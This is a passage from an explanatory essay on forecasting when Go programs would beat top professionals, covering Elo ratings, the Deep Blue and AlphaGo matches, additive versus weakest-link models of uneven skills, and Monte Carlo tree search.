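# Forecasting when machines would beat top professionals at Go, and how uneven progress across skills affects the date

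## The two games, how strength is measured, and when the machines won

Chess and Go are two-player board games in which computer programs overtook the best humans about twenty years apart. Deep Blue, a machine built by IBM, beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997. AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat the strongest Go professionals between March 2016 and May 2017. Programmers, players and futurists had tried for decades to predict when machines would win, and anyone can now check their predictions against the results. Few other fields allow this check, because few have a known date on which a machine first beat the best person.

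A program can beat the best humans while it is still worse than they are at part of the task, provided its lead elsewhere is large enough. To forecast when that will happen, a forecaster needs to know something about the games and the skills they reward, and needs a common scale of strength.

### What the players are trying to do

Chess uses a board of 64 squares. Each side starts with sixteen pieces of six kinds, and the aim is checkmate, an attack on the opposing king that no legal move can stop. A Go board starts empty and has 361 points, where the lines of a 19 by 19 grid cross. The players take turns placing a stone on a point. Stones never move once placed, but a player can capture a group by occupying every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. White, who moves second, gets a few points in compensation, usually with an extra half-point to rule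 out a draw.

A typical position has about 35 legal moves in chess and 250 in Go, according to *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016). Go games also last longer, about 150 plies (moves by one player) compared with 80 in chess.

The other important difference is how easily one can tell who is ahead. In chess, adding up the pieces gives a rough answer. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* lists the usual values in hundredths of a pawn: 300 to 350 for a knight or bishop, around 500 for a rook, and 850 to 1,000 for the queen. A player with a rook against a bishop is ahead by one and a half to two pawns, which a program can work out almost instantly. The sum is wrong in many positions, since an exposed king can matter more than a rook. Chess programs therefore use it as a starting point and add corrections.

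No such simple count works in Go. The stones are all alike and the players place them alternately, so unless someone has captured a large group, the two totals stay nearly equal whoever is ahead. The score depends on territory, which is unsettled for most of the game. A wall of stones may end up enclosing forty points or none, and a group that looks solid may already be dead, meaning the opponent can capture it whenever they choose. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe facing this problem when they trained AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo that learned only from games against itself. The scoring rules that people use give no well-defined result until the players have settled the boundaries, so the training games needed a different rule.

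A strong player needs both judgement and calculation. Judgement, which programmers call evaluation, is telling how good a position is without playing it out. Calculation, which Go players call reading and programmers call search, is looking ahead through sequences of moves.

### Elo ratings

The usual number for playing strength is the Elo rating, which Arpad Elo designed for the United States Chess Federation and which now serves many games and sports. A rating means nothing by itself. What matters is the difference *d* between two players' ratings, which gives the share of the points that the stronger one should expect over a series of games, with a draw counting as half:

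expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Equal ratings give one half. A lead of 200 points gives just under 76%, and a lead of 400 about 91%.

Rearranging the formula gives the rating difference implied by a result. If *s* is the score, then *d* = 400 × log₁₀(*s*/(1 − *s*)). AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, the version that had beaten the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie. The ratio 89/11 is 8.09 and its logarithm is 0.908, so the implied lead is about 363 points. With only 100 games, the true lead could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 260 to 470. In a separate tournament at five seconds a move, Silver and colleagues rated the two programs at 5,185 and 4,858, a gap of 327.

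The scarcity of games between programs and people is a worse problem for forecasting than sampling error. Games between programs tie the programs' ratings to each other, but only games against people tie them to the human scale. Regan puts the number of notable human–computer chess games played under standard tournament conditions over forty years in the low hundreds, with at most a dozen for any major version of a machine. AlphaGo played thirteen games in total in its matches against Fan Hui, Lee Sedol and Ke Jie. Anyone who extrapolated machine ratings to predict when they would reach the human champion's was therefore relying on an uncertain link between the two scales.

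### Grades and handicap stones

Go players had their own scale long before Elo. Beginners start at around 30 kyu, and the number falls to 1 kyu as they improve. The next rank is 1 dan, and the number then rises, up to 7 dan for amateurs. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 dan to 9 dan.

A difference of one amateur grade corresponds to about one handicap stone, an extra stone that the weaker player puts on the board before the game begins. A 3 dan who gives a 1 dan two stones should win about half the time. Silver and colleagues equated one amateur dan on KGS, an online Go server, with roughly 230 Elo points, which gives the stronger player a 79% chance of winning a game without a handicap.

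Handicap games let forecasters measure the strength of programs that would lose every even game. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, from computer-go.info, charts public matches between people and leading programs. At the end of 1997, a few months after Kasparov's defeat at chess, the leading Go program, Handtalk, took eleven stones against each of three Taiwanese trainee professionals and beat two of them. The chart treats the trainees as amateur 6 dans and counts a handicap of *n* stones as *n* − ½ ranks, since the first stone only gives Black the opening move without the usual compensation to White. That puts Handtalk at about 6 kyu, the level of an ordinary club player.

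Professional grades are much closer together. The same chart puts a third of a stone between one grade and the next, so the range from 1 to 9 dan spans less than three stones, and it equates a professional 1 dan with an amateur 6⅓ dan. Professional bodies do not award these grades by handicap. All professionals have met a very high entry standard, and the nine grades divide the narrow range of strength above it. Small differences in strength still affect results, because strong players are better at turning a slight advantage into a win. The highest grade is 9 dan, so the best player in the world and an unremarkable 9 dan hold the same grade.

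This affects the dates because a program that can beat some professional in an even game needs to improve by only two or three stones to beat them all.

### The matches

All four of these matches consisted of even games.

| Date | Program | Opponent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1997 | Deep Blue | Garry Kasparov, world chess champion | 3½–2½ |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo | Fan Hui, professional 2 dan and European champion | 5–0 |
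| March 2016 | AlphaGo | Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles | 4–1 |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo | Ke Jie, first in the world rankings | 3–0 |

The chess result was the narrowest. Deep Blue, which could examine 200 million positions a second, played Kasparov in February 1996. According to *Deep Blue*, IBM's history of the project, the machine won the first game, the first time a computer had beaten a reigning champion at regular time limits, but lost the match 4–2. In the 1997 rematch, Kasparov won the first game, Deep Blue won the second, the next three were draws, and Deep Blue won the sixth.

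By the Elo formula, a score of 3½ out of 6 implies a rating lead of 58 points, but six games are far too few to distinguish that from zero. Regan also rated the moves themselves by comparing them with the choices of a much later chess program. This gave Deep Blue a rating of 2,850, give or take 190, and Kasparov 2,585, give or take 260. The ranges overlap, and using a program to judge the moves may favor the computer. Later matches also suggest that the two sides were close for some years. Regan lists a 4–4 draw between Vladimir Kramnik and Deep Fritz in 2002, and two drawn matches between Kasparov and other programs in 2003. Lopsided results against top players came only in 2005 and 2006, when Hydra beat Michael Adams 5½–½ and Deep Fritz beat Kramnik 4–2.

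The period of doubt was much shorter in Go. Fan Hui lost all five formal games in London between 5 and 9 October 2015, and DeepMind kept the result quiet until January. Toby Manning of the British Go Association refereed the match. His report, *AlphaGo v Fan Hui match*, mentions five faster afternoon games, not counted in the 5–0, and Fan's belief that longer time limits would have helped him. It also quotes Hajin Lee, a Korean professional who commented on the first four games. She had the impression that AlphaGo was stronger than Fan, but doubted that it was ready for the world's top professionals. About six weeks after the report appeared, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in Seoul.

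A newer version, AlphaGo Master, then won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals in January 2017. Master was also the version that defeated Ke Jie, according to *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017). Ke Jie lost the first of their three games by half a point, the smallest possible margin. But AlphaGo chose moves to maximize its probability of winning, not the size of its win, so the margin is a poor measure of how close he came.

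### Which event settles a forecast

"When will a computer beat a professional at Go?" has at least three reasonable answers: October 2015 for any professional at all, March 2016 for a player of the very top class, and May 2017 for the player who stood first in the rankings. (Ke Jie had held that place since late 2014, so Lee Sedol was not the top-ranked player when he lost.)

A forecast in January 2014 that machines would beat top Go professionals in ten years would have been too long by a factor of nearly six if the win over Fan Hui counts, since that came 21 months later. If only the win over Ke Jie counts, the wait was 40 months and the forecast was too long by a factor of three. A forecast of "before the end of 2016" would have been right about Fan Hui and Lee Sedol but wrong about Ke Jie.

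Real forecasts are often vague on this point. In January 2016 DeepMind gave two versions of the expert view it had overturned. In their paper, Silver and colleagues wrote that a win over a human professional, on the full board and without handicap, had been thought at least a decade away. In the accompanying announcement, *AlphaGo*, Silver and Hassabis (2016) wrote of another ten years before a computer could beat one of the world's "elite group of Go professionals". The match with Fan Hui plainly settles the first version. Whether it settles the second depends on whether a European champion ranked professional 2 dan belongs to the elite. The announcement calls him an elite player, while Hajin Lee's comment implies that he was below the world's top professionals.

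The choice can matter much more in chess than it did in Go. Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in regulation play when it defeated Bent Larsen in 1988, nine years before Deep Blue won its match against Kasparov. AlphaGo took only nineteen months to go from beating its first professional to beating the top-ranked one. By the conversion rules above, Fan Hui is seven professional grades below a 9 dan, or about 2⅓ stones. That is about 540 Elo points if the amateur figure of 230 a stone also applies to professionals. Silver and colleagues rated the version that beat Lee Sedol 595 points above the one that had beaten Fan five months earlier. Deep Thought, rated 2,552, was only about 300 points below Kasparov at his peak, but chess machines took longer to close this smaller gap because they were improving more slowly.

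A match win is also weaker evidence than it looks. If two equal players never draw, a given side will win 3–0 one time in eight, and 4–1 or better nearly one time in five. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, accepts that beating Ke Jie did not in itself show that AlphaGo was the better player, but uses another argument to reach 2017. By October AlphaGo Zero was scoring 89% against the version Ke Jie had faced. If that older version would have won more than 11% of its games against him, then Zero would have won more than half. A player with only an 11% chance in each game would win three in a row about once in 750 attempts, so the older version's chance was probably higher than that. The argument assumes that a program which beats another program will do correspondingly better against a person, which may not hold exactly. But the 60 straight online wins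 support the same conclusion, and 2017 seems secure as the latest plausible date.

The most useful definition of the crossing date is the date when the best program first beats the best human in an even match. For chess, that is May 1997, with little dispute, since Kasparov was both champion and top-rated. For Go, it is March 2016 if Lee Sedol counts as the best human because of his record, or May 2017 if Ke Jie does because of his ranking. The fourteen-month difference matters a lot for a forecast made in 2014 but hardly at all for one made in the 1990s.

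None of these events required the program to be better at everything. In one of the games against Fan Hui, by Manning's account, AlphaGo gave away a very large corner for too little in return. Fan could have reached a winning position, but he overplayed a few moves later and lost. Machines improve faster at some skills than at others, an unevenness now often called jaggedness, but a game of chess or Go has a single result that depends on all the skills together. Forecasting the crossing date means estimating when the machine's leads in some skills will outweigh the human's leads in others.

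## How strength in one skill can outweigh weakness in another

Deep Blue beat Kasparov by evaluating about 200 million chess positions a second, although it judged each one far less well than he did. Feng-hsiung Hsu, the machine's designer, wrote in *Cracking Go* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007) that it probably judged a single position no better than a middling amateur would.

### Deep Blue's design

Deep Blue ran on 480 custom-built processors, each of which could search up to 2.5 million positions a second. Together they could in theory search more than a billion, but coordinating them held the sustained speed to 200 million. The machine graded a position with the usual piece count, corrected for positional factors that grandmasters had helped to choose. Regan explains that in chess programs generally, these factors include pawn structure, piece mobility and king safety. Deep Blue's grading was crude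 partly by choice, because each extra factor takes time to compute and so reduces the number of positions it can grade.

Before programmers settled on this design, most of them spent the late 1940s to the late 1970s trying to make programs examine only the lines that a human would find meaningful. According to Hsu, no such program got beyond the level of a typical keen tournament player. David Slate and Larry Atkins of Northwestern University then succeeded with Chess 4.x, which looked at every legal move, every reply, and so on to a set depth. Hsu calls this method a "substitution of search for judgment". When Slate and Atkins moved the program to a supercomputer, it won a tournament among players two classes above the level they had expected of it.

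Improving a chess machine's judgement was slow work, and increasing its search speed was easier. At a 1991 panel, Hsu said that capable chess experts had revised the formula that Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, used to grade positions (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991, *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence*). Several rounds of changes brought no significant improvement, and some made the machine play worse. Hsu thought the experts had introduced their own prejudices, and proposed using statistics from high-quality games to set the formula's weights.

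### How looking ahead repairs poor judgement

A chess program that can only count pieces can still choose better moves by looking further ahead. For example, White's queen might be able to capture a pawn that another black pawn defends. If the program looks one ply ahead, it grades the capture +1 and a quiet move 0, so it captures the pawn. If it looks two plies ahead, it sees that Black can take the queen, which is worth about nine pawns. The grade for the capture drops to −8, and the program chooses the quiet move. It still grades positions with the same crude count, but it now counts after Black's reply, when the queen is already lost.

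The general procedure, called minimax, repeats this step. Write *e*₀(*p*) for the raw grade of position *p* from the point of view of the player to move. The grade after looking *n* plies ahead is

*e*ₙ(*p*) = the largest value of −*e*ₙ₋₁(*p*′) over all positions *p*′ that one legal move can reach

The minus sign is needed because whatever is good for the opponent is bad for the player choosing the move. The program directly grades only the deepest positions in the search, then works backward from those grades, assuming each side picks its best move.

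Deep search can make up for weak judgement because much of judgement is predicting what will happen later in the game. A chess master who calls a king exposed is predicting that checks will eventually win something. A program that only counts pieces can't assess whether a king is exposed, but if it searches deep enough, it will reach the position where the piece is gone. When a line ends in checkmate or a forced draw, the rules determine its exact value, so the program doesn't need judgement to evaluate it.

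Minimax can make grades more reliable partly because the raw grades of nearby positions tend to share the same errors. Positions a few plies apart look much alike, so a formula that overrates White's attack in one will probably overrate it in the others too. The program only needs to rank the moves correctly, and an error common to all of them leaves the ranking unchanged. If the errors were random and independent, choosing the best of thirty moves would tend to favor the one with the luckiest error, and every further ply would repeat the selection.

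Where the search stops also matters. If it stopped just after the queen took the pawn, the count would be +1 again. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) explains that conventional engines rely on the raw grade only in "quiet" positions, with no captures or checks pending. In other positions, they play out the pending captures and checks before grading. Deep Blue typically looked 12 plies ahead in every line and 40 or more in selected ones.

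Searching twelve plies would take far too long without a shortcut called alpha-beta pruning. With 38 legal moves at each turn, there are about 10¹⁹ sequences of that length, which Deep Blue would have needed about 1,500 years to search. Suppose the program has found a move that keeps the game level and is now examining another. If the opponent's first reply to the second move wins a rook, the program can drop that move without examining the remaining replies, because it is already worse than the first. According to Hsu, this cuts the 10¹⁹ positions to about 4 billion, which Deep Blue could search in 20 seconds. The program still chooses the same move it would if it examined everything.

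But search corrects only errors whose consequences fall within its reach. A pawn weakness that will lose an endgame thirty moves later lies well beyond 12 plies, so the machine had to rely on its amateur-level grade of the position. Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, told the 1991 panel that it was still very easy to set up a position that a program could not understand, and that making the machine a thousand times faster would not help. He expected conventional methods to fall short of beating the world champion in a match "for a long time to come". Deep Blue won such a match six years later. Schaeffer may well have been right about the positions, but he was wrong to assume that this weakness would decide the match.

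### The additive and weakest-link rules

Schaeffer's argument and Deep Blue's victory suggest two different rules for combining skills. One is an additive rule, where a lead in one skill makes up for a deficit in another. The other is a weakest-link rule, where the worst skill limits overall performance and a lead in another skill doesn't help until the worst one catches up.

The difference in dates can be large. In a hypothetical example, a machine starts 10 points behind the best human in calculation and gains 1 point a year. It starts 20 points behind in judgement and gains half a point a year. Both skills count equally.

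Under the additive rule, the machine must make up 30 points in total, at 1.5 points a year, so it draws level after 20 years. By then it is 10 points ahead in calculation and still 10 points behind in judgement. Under the weakest-link rule, it must close the gap in judgement, which takes 40 years. Its lead in calculation grows to 30 points by then, but this does not make the date any earlier.

If judgement improved by only a quarter of a point a year, half its original rate, the additive forecast would rise from 20 years to 24, while the weakest-link forecast would double from 40 to 80. If judgement stopped improving altogether, the additive rule would still give a crossing after 30 years, but the weakest-link rule would give none. If calculation improved by 2 points a year rather than 1, with judgement at its original rate, the additive forecast would fall from 20 years to 12 and the weakest-link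 forecast would stay at 40. Which trend a forecaster should watch therefore depends on which rule they use.

Neither rule has to hold exactly. Economists use a formula, the constant-elasticity mean, to describe how far one input to production can replace another, and it contains both rules as special cases. If *C* is the level of calculation, *J* the level of judgement and *w* the weight on calculation, then

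overall strength = (*w* × *C*^ρ + (1 − *w*) × *J*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ (rho) sets how easily one skill can replace the other. At ρ = 1 the formula is a weighted average, which is the additive rule. As ρ falls, the weaker skill counts for more, and as ρ approaches minus infinity the result approaches the smaller of *C* and *J*, which is the weakest-link rule. (At ρ = 0 the formula is undefined, but its limit is the geometric mean.) The formula requires skill levels, not just gaps, so this example puts the human at 100 in both skills and starts the machine at 90 and 80.

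| Value of ρ | Years to crossing, judgement gaining 0.5 a year | Years to crossing, judgement gaining 0.25 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (additive) | 20 | 24 |
| 0 | 20.7 | 25.7 |
| −1 | 21.4 | 27.7 |
| −10 | 28.4 | 53.7 |
| Minus infinity (weakest link) | 40 | 80 |

A moderate departure from the additive rule hardly changes the date in this example, partly because gaps of 10 and 20 points are small next to a human level of 100. If the human level were 30, with the same gaps and the original rates, ρ = −1 would give 25 years instead of 21.4. The additive rule is a better approximation when the machine is already fairly close to the human in every skill than when it has almost no ability in one of them.

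Deep Blue's win fits the additive end much better than the other, because the machine won while still behind in at least one skill, if Hsu's estimate of its grading is about right. A loss by a machine that is behind in one skill can't be used to distinguish between the rules, because both allow for it. In August 1992, for example, the checkers champion Marion Tinsley beat Chinook, a program with deep search and large endgame databases, by four wins to two in a 40-game match. *A Re-examination of Brute-Force Search* (Schaeffer, Lu and colleagues, 1993) concluded that existing brute-force techniques alone would not be enough to beat human champions at games as complex as checkers. But Chinook's lead in calculation may have been too small in 1992 to make up for its other deficits.

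### Experiments that trade search against judgement

Programs make better test subjects than people here, because an experimenter can change a program's search and leave its judgement alone.

Junghanns and Schaeffer (1997) point out in *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited* that a player with perfect knowledge of a game needs no search, and a player who can search to the end of every line needs no knowledge. Real programs fall between these extremes, though the extremes are attainable in small regions of chess. Regan describes 140 terabytes of tables that hold perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces, so a program that consults them doesn't need to search. The extremes also show that a program's strength can't always be limited by its weaker skill, because then a program with no knowledge would be hopeless however far it searched.

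The rate at which one skill makes up for another changes between the extremes. Junghanns and Schaeffer drew a trade-off curve for chess, Othello and checkers and supported it with experiments. Earlier chess results appeared to contradict the curve, because strength seemed to rise by the same amount with every added ply. Junghanns and Schaeffer attributed this to peculiarities of chess and chess programs. A companion study, *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1997), confirmed that a program searching one ply deeper than its opponent scores about 80%, but it also found diminishing returns. Programs searching up to 9 plies made so many errors that each extra ply still corrected many of them, which hid the decline. Deeper search may therefore give steady gains only while the program still makes frequent mistakes.

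AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi purely by playing against itself, tested whether better judgment of positions could make up for searching fewer of them. Its chess opponent was Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, which used a hand-built grading formula and alpha-beta search, much like Deep Blue. For each position, AlphaZero's neural network estimated the result and the probability that each move was worth examining. These estimates guided its search toward the most promising lines. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) report in *AlphaZero* that a human grandmaster considers hundreds of moves per decision, AlphaZero tens of thousands and a conventional engine tens of millions.

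*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) gives the full results. AlphaZero examined 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish 60 million. In 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. Its score of 57% corresponds to an Elo lead of only 52 points, although the high share of draws makes rating gaps between strong chess programs look small.

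After complaints that an earlier match had been unfair to Stockfish, the new match allowed three hours a game plus 15 seconds a move. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*, a Chess.com report, describes this as ample time for any engine. When DeepMind cut only AlphaZero's thinking time, AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's time, and Stockfish came out ahead only when it had thirty times as much. Since AlphaZero already examined a thousand times fewer positions per second, the break-even point lay between 10,000 and 30,000 Stockfish positions for each AlphaZero position. The ratio was different in shogi, where AlphaZero won 46% of its games against the champion program Elmo with a hundredth of the time and about one position for every 40,000 of Elmo's.

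These ratios overstate what judgement alone achieved. One pass through AlphaZero's network takes far more arithmetic than Stockfish needs to grade a position, AlphaZero ran on specialized chips, and the two programs used different search methods. Still, AlphaZero examined far fewer positions and won because it got more information from each one. Deep Blue had done the opposite, examining more positions and getting less information from each.

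*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) tests how well a program can play chess by judgement alone, with no search. The researchers used the chess engine Stockfish 16 to grade every legal move in every position from 10 million games on the server Lichess, about 15 billion grades in all. They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, to predict the grades. Their program plays the legal move with the highest predicted grade, without examining any possible replies.

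Their largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a Lichess rating of 2,895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, many of which require a sequence of correct moves. The program did get some help from search. It sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing the game, so when its five best moves all looked more than 99% certain to win, Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish check them and pick one.

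The grades that the network learned from also came from Stockfish's search, which took the equivalent of nearly 9,000 days on a single processor. AlphaZero's network learned similarly, by training on the choices its own search had made. Because a network can learn judgement from the results of search, progress in search can later lead to progress in judgement, and a forecaster who treats the two skills as separate trends could miss this.

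Ruoss and colleagues also rated other programs' networks with and without search, in a tournament of 400 games per pair. Their ratings allow a fairly direct check of the additive rule. Leela Chess Zero is a volunteer-built program modeled on AlphaZero, and its network in the tournament was clearly stronger than AlphaZero's.

| Network | Playing from its position grades alone | With a search of 400 simulations per move | Gain from search |
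|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,992 | 2,470 | 478 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,418 | 2,858 | 440 |

If the effects of the two skills add, search should bring both networks the same number of points. If the weaker skill holds back the stronger, search should bring more to Leela, because its judgement is better. The gains were close to equal, and the difference of 38 points is about the size of the combined margin of error. When the networks play from their move probabilities instead, search adds 693 points for AlphaZero and 566 for Leela, so the better network gained less. Neither comparison shows the weaker skill holding back the stronger. Better judgement also nearly made up for the lack of search, since Leela without search was only 52 points below AlphaZero with it.

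This test is small, with two networks and one modest amount of search, and Ruoss and colleagues caution against reading much into comparisons between differently trained engines. Its result also points in the opposite direction from the 2017 study, in which Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did. That finding could mean that better judgement makes search more productive. But AlphaZero and Stockfish differ in their search method as well as their judgement, so the comparison between AlphaZero and Leela is cleaner.

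Ruoss and colleagues' network remained weaker than Stockfish. Nearly doubling its size, from 136 to 270 million parameters, added only 40 points, and they were unsure whether further growth would be enough. A better design helped more. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero Team, 2024) describes a transformer adapted to chess, and Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that versions of similar size outperform theirs with less computation. The paper shows it correctly judging a fortress, a position in which the side with fewer pieces cannot lose because the opponent cannot break through. Conventional search struggles with fortresses because nothing decisive happens however far ahead it looks. The strongest engines in 2024 still used both skills, searching ahead and judging positions, and Stockfish had by then replaced its hand-built formula for judging positions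 with a small neural network.

### When an opponent can choose the battleground

The additive rule assumes that each skill has a fixed weight, but an opponent will try to change the weights. A player who knows that a program calculates well but has poor judgement can avoid open positions full of captures and aim for closed ones, where little happens for many moves and the result depends on judgement. Strong players used this approach against computers for years. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler, whom DeepMind quotes on AlphaZero's games, says that traditional engines "can drift" in positions with no calculable solution.

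In the worked example, the machine led by 10 points in calculation and trailed by 10 in judgement after 20 years, which made an even match with equal weights. If the human can steer the games so that calculation counts for 40% and judgement for 60%, the machine is 2 points short at that date, and the crossing moves to about 23 years. If the human can push the weight on calculation down to 25%, the crossing comes after 28 years. With total control, only judgement counts and the crossing comes after 40 years, the same date the weakest-link rule gives. The additive rule therefore turns into the weakest-link rule as the human gains control over which skill the games test.

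In practice, neither side fully controls which positions arise. Schaeffer was talking about setting up a position that a program handles badly, but a player in a match has to reach such a position from the normal starting point, against an opponent that chooses half the moves. If a plan takes thirty moves to prepare, the player must also avoid tactical mistakes throughout, because the machine will exploit them. The machine can steer the game too, at least by choosing moves that lead to positions where its pieces are active and there are many threats. Kasparov knew what he was facing in 1997, but he could not keep the games in positions that suited him for long enough. Steering toward such positions may still have delayed the machines' dominance, and could be one reason why matches between champions and programs stayed close until 2003.

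Ruoss and colleagues' results suggest that the opponent can matter a lot. Their network rated 2,895 against people on Lichess but only 2,299 against other programs. They offer three explanations. First, people resign lost positions, while programs play on and sometimes profit because the network plays aimlessly when it is winning. Second, people and programs seldom meet on Lichess, so their ratings may not be comparable. Third, the network makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs punish more reliably than people do. Ruoss and colleagues did not try to separate these effects, so the whole gap of almost 600 points cannot be attributed to weak calculation. If the third explanation accounts for much of the gap, then how much a weakness matters depends on the opponent, and games between programs may give the wrong estimate of how much strength in one skill offsets weakness in another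 against people.

Search also needs a useful way to grade the positions it reaches. In chess, counting the pieces provides one that takes very little computation. If the grades carried no information, looking ahead would find forced checkmates and not much else. Hsu credited some of the later progress in chess to better grading and more selective search, not just to greater depth. How much a program gains from speed depends on whether the game has a useful grade that is quick to compute, and Go does not.

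## Why the chess method stalled in Go, and what got past it

Go lacks a quick way to grade positions, and it has too many legal moves for a search to go as deep as Deep Blue's. For nearly ten years after Kasparov's defeat, nobody found a good substitute for the chess method.

### Too many moves, and no quick way to keep score

Alpha-beta pruning helps less in Go than in chess. At its most effective, pruning cuts the number of positions to roughly the square root of the full count. Each extra ply then multiplies the work by the square root of the number of legal moves. That factor is about 6 in chess and about 16 in Go, assuming 250 legal moves. Deep Blue searched 12 plies deep by examining 4 billion positions, and a Go program examining the same number would reach about 8 plies, or four moves by each side.

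Grading the resulting positions was harder still, because the score depends on which groups of stones will survive. A group is alive if it can surround two separate empty points, which players call eyes. To capture it, the opponent would have to fill both eyes, and the rules forbid placing a stone in either one while the other is open. A group that can make only one eye is dead once the opponent surrounds it.

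Suppose a group of 15 stones surrounds 5 empty points. Under the common rule that gives a point for each empty point controlled and another for each captured stone, the group's owner gets 5 points if it lives. If it dies, the opponent gets 15 points for the stones and 20 for the area they leave behind. The difference is 40 points, and half a point can decide a game. Finding out whether the group lives may require working through a fight of twenty moves or more, so a program often cannot evaluate a position without searching the kind of long sequence that evaluation was meant to avoid.

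According to *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, even the best scoring formulas known at the time judged positions at a beginner's level. They had to weigh secure territory against prospects elsewhere on the board, and a stone placed in the opening can affect the result hundreds of moves later.

*Computer Go* (Bouzy and Cazenave, 2001) used small boards to work out whether the size of the search or the difficulty of evaluating positions was the bigger obstacle. By the estimates it cites, solving Go on a 9 by 9 board would take a search of about 10⁸⁵ positions, compared with 10¹²³ for chess. If size were the main problem, programs should have been better at small-board Go than at chess, but people still beat them easily on the small board. Bouzy and Cazenave concluded that the difficulty lay in evaluation. They rejected the objection that programmers had put less work into the small board,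 but it has some force, since they also mention that 9 by 9 competitions were rare.

### Why faster processors bought little

By 2001 Go programs relied on a lot of hand-written knowledge. Bouzy and Cazenave describe influence functions, in which a stone's effect on the points around it fades with distance, as well as libraries of stone patterns and many small searches to check whether a particular group could escape capture. Some programs outplayed the best professionals in endgame positions that mathematicians had constructed to illustrate a theory of independent subgames. This helped very little in real games, because a perfect endgame can't save a program that has lost two large groups by move 100.

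Nick Wedd, who compiled the record of human–computer games at computer-go.info, writes that increasing processor power had little effect on Go programs from about 2000 to 2006. Processor power was doubling every two years, so machines became about eight times as fast over that period. Chess programs used the extra speed to look further ahead, but Go programs could not use it effectively. Wedd's claim is a close observer's judgement rather than an experimental result, and the public matches of those years were probably too few to reveal a small gain. But it is consistent with the arithmetic, since an eightfold increase in speed lets a program search only about three quarters of a ply deeper in Go, compared with a little over one ply in chess.

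Searching deeper may also have helped less in Go. Deep search works in chess partly because a formula that grades positions makes the same errors on nearby ones. In Go, a single stone can decide whether a large group lives, so positions that look almost identical can have very different true values, and a crude formula will make different errors on each.

### Monte Carlo tree search

A finished game of Go is easy to score, so a program can grade an unfinished position by playing it out to the end thousands of times, with random moves for both sides. The grade is the share of those games won. A hopelessly weak group dies in most of them, which lowers its owner's grade even though the program has no rule about eyes.

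Before 2006, Bouzy and Cazenave had reported that a very simple program of this kind beat much more complex ones on the 9 by 9 board. In *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Coulom combined the simulations with a search tree, so that the program could spend most of them on the moves that were doing well. His program, Crazy Stone, won the 9 by 9 division of the 2006 Computer Olympiad in Turin, a result that *Parallel Monte-Carlo Tree Search* describes as a breakthrough.

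In each simulation, the program starts from the current position and follows the most promising moves through the tree built so far. At the edge of the tree, it switches to random moves and plays to the end of the game. It then adds the result to the totals for every position in the tree it passed through. Finally, it adds one new position to the tree.

To decide which move is most promising, many programs used a rule by Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári, which gives each move *a* in position *s* the score

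*Z*(*s*, *a*) = *W*(*s*, *a*)/*N*(*s*, *a*) + *C* × √(ln *N*(*s*)/*N*(*s*, *a*))

Here *W*(*s*, *a*) is the number of simulated games won after the move, *N*(*s*, *a*) is the number of times the program has tried it, *N*(*s*) is the total number of simulations from the position, and *C* is a constant that the programmer sets. The first term is the move's win rate. The second is a bonus for moves with few tries, whose win rates are still uncertain.

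Suppose a program has run 100 simulations, in which move A won 48 of 80 and move B won 10 of 20. With *C* = 1, A scores 0.60 + 0.24 = 0.84 and B scores 0.50 + 0.48 = 0.98, so the program tries B next even though B has a lower win rate. If B keeps winning half its games, its bonus shrinks, and after about twenty more tries the program returns to A. When time runs out, the program normally plays the move with the most wins, not the one with the highest win rate. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), who helped develop the Go program Fuego, explain that 65,000 wins in 100,000 tries is a safer guide than 7 wins in 10.

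This method eased both obstacles. Bad moves receive few simulations, so the tree grows deep along a few good lines instead of spreading evenly over 250 moves. With a large enough *C*, the grades eventually converge on the true values, although this may take impractically long. More simulations therefore generally make the program stronger, and programmers can easily divide them among many processors. According to Wedd, better hardware began making Go programs stronger again when this method arrived.

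Programs improved very quickly on the 9 by 9 board. Fuego beat Chou Chun-hsun, one of the world's top professionals, in an even game in August 2009, and by 2014 Schaeffer and colleagues considered the best programs equal to the best people there. On the full board, programs had risen from weak kyu grades to strong amateur dan grades, but progress had slowed. So board size did matter once programs had a usable way to grade positions, because they caught up with people on the small board years before they did on the large one.

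### Where simulated games misled

Random games judge a position poorly when one side can survive only by playing a series of exact moves. If a group needs ten correct replies in a row and the simulation plays each one half the time, the group lives in about one simulated game in a thousand. The program will treat the group as dead, although a competent player would save it. Capturing races, in which two surrounded groups each try to capture the other first, cause similar trouble. A strong player can often tell who will win by counting the moves each side needs, but random play can make the race look close.

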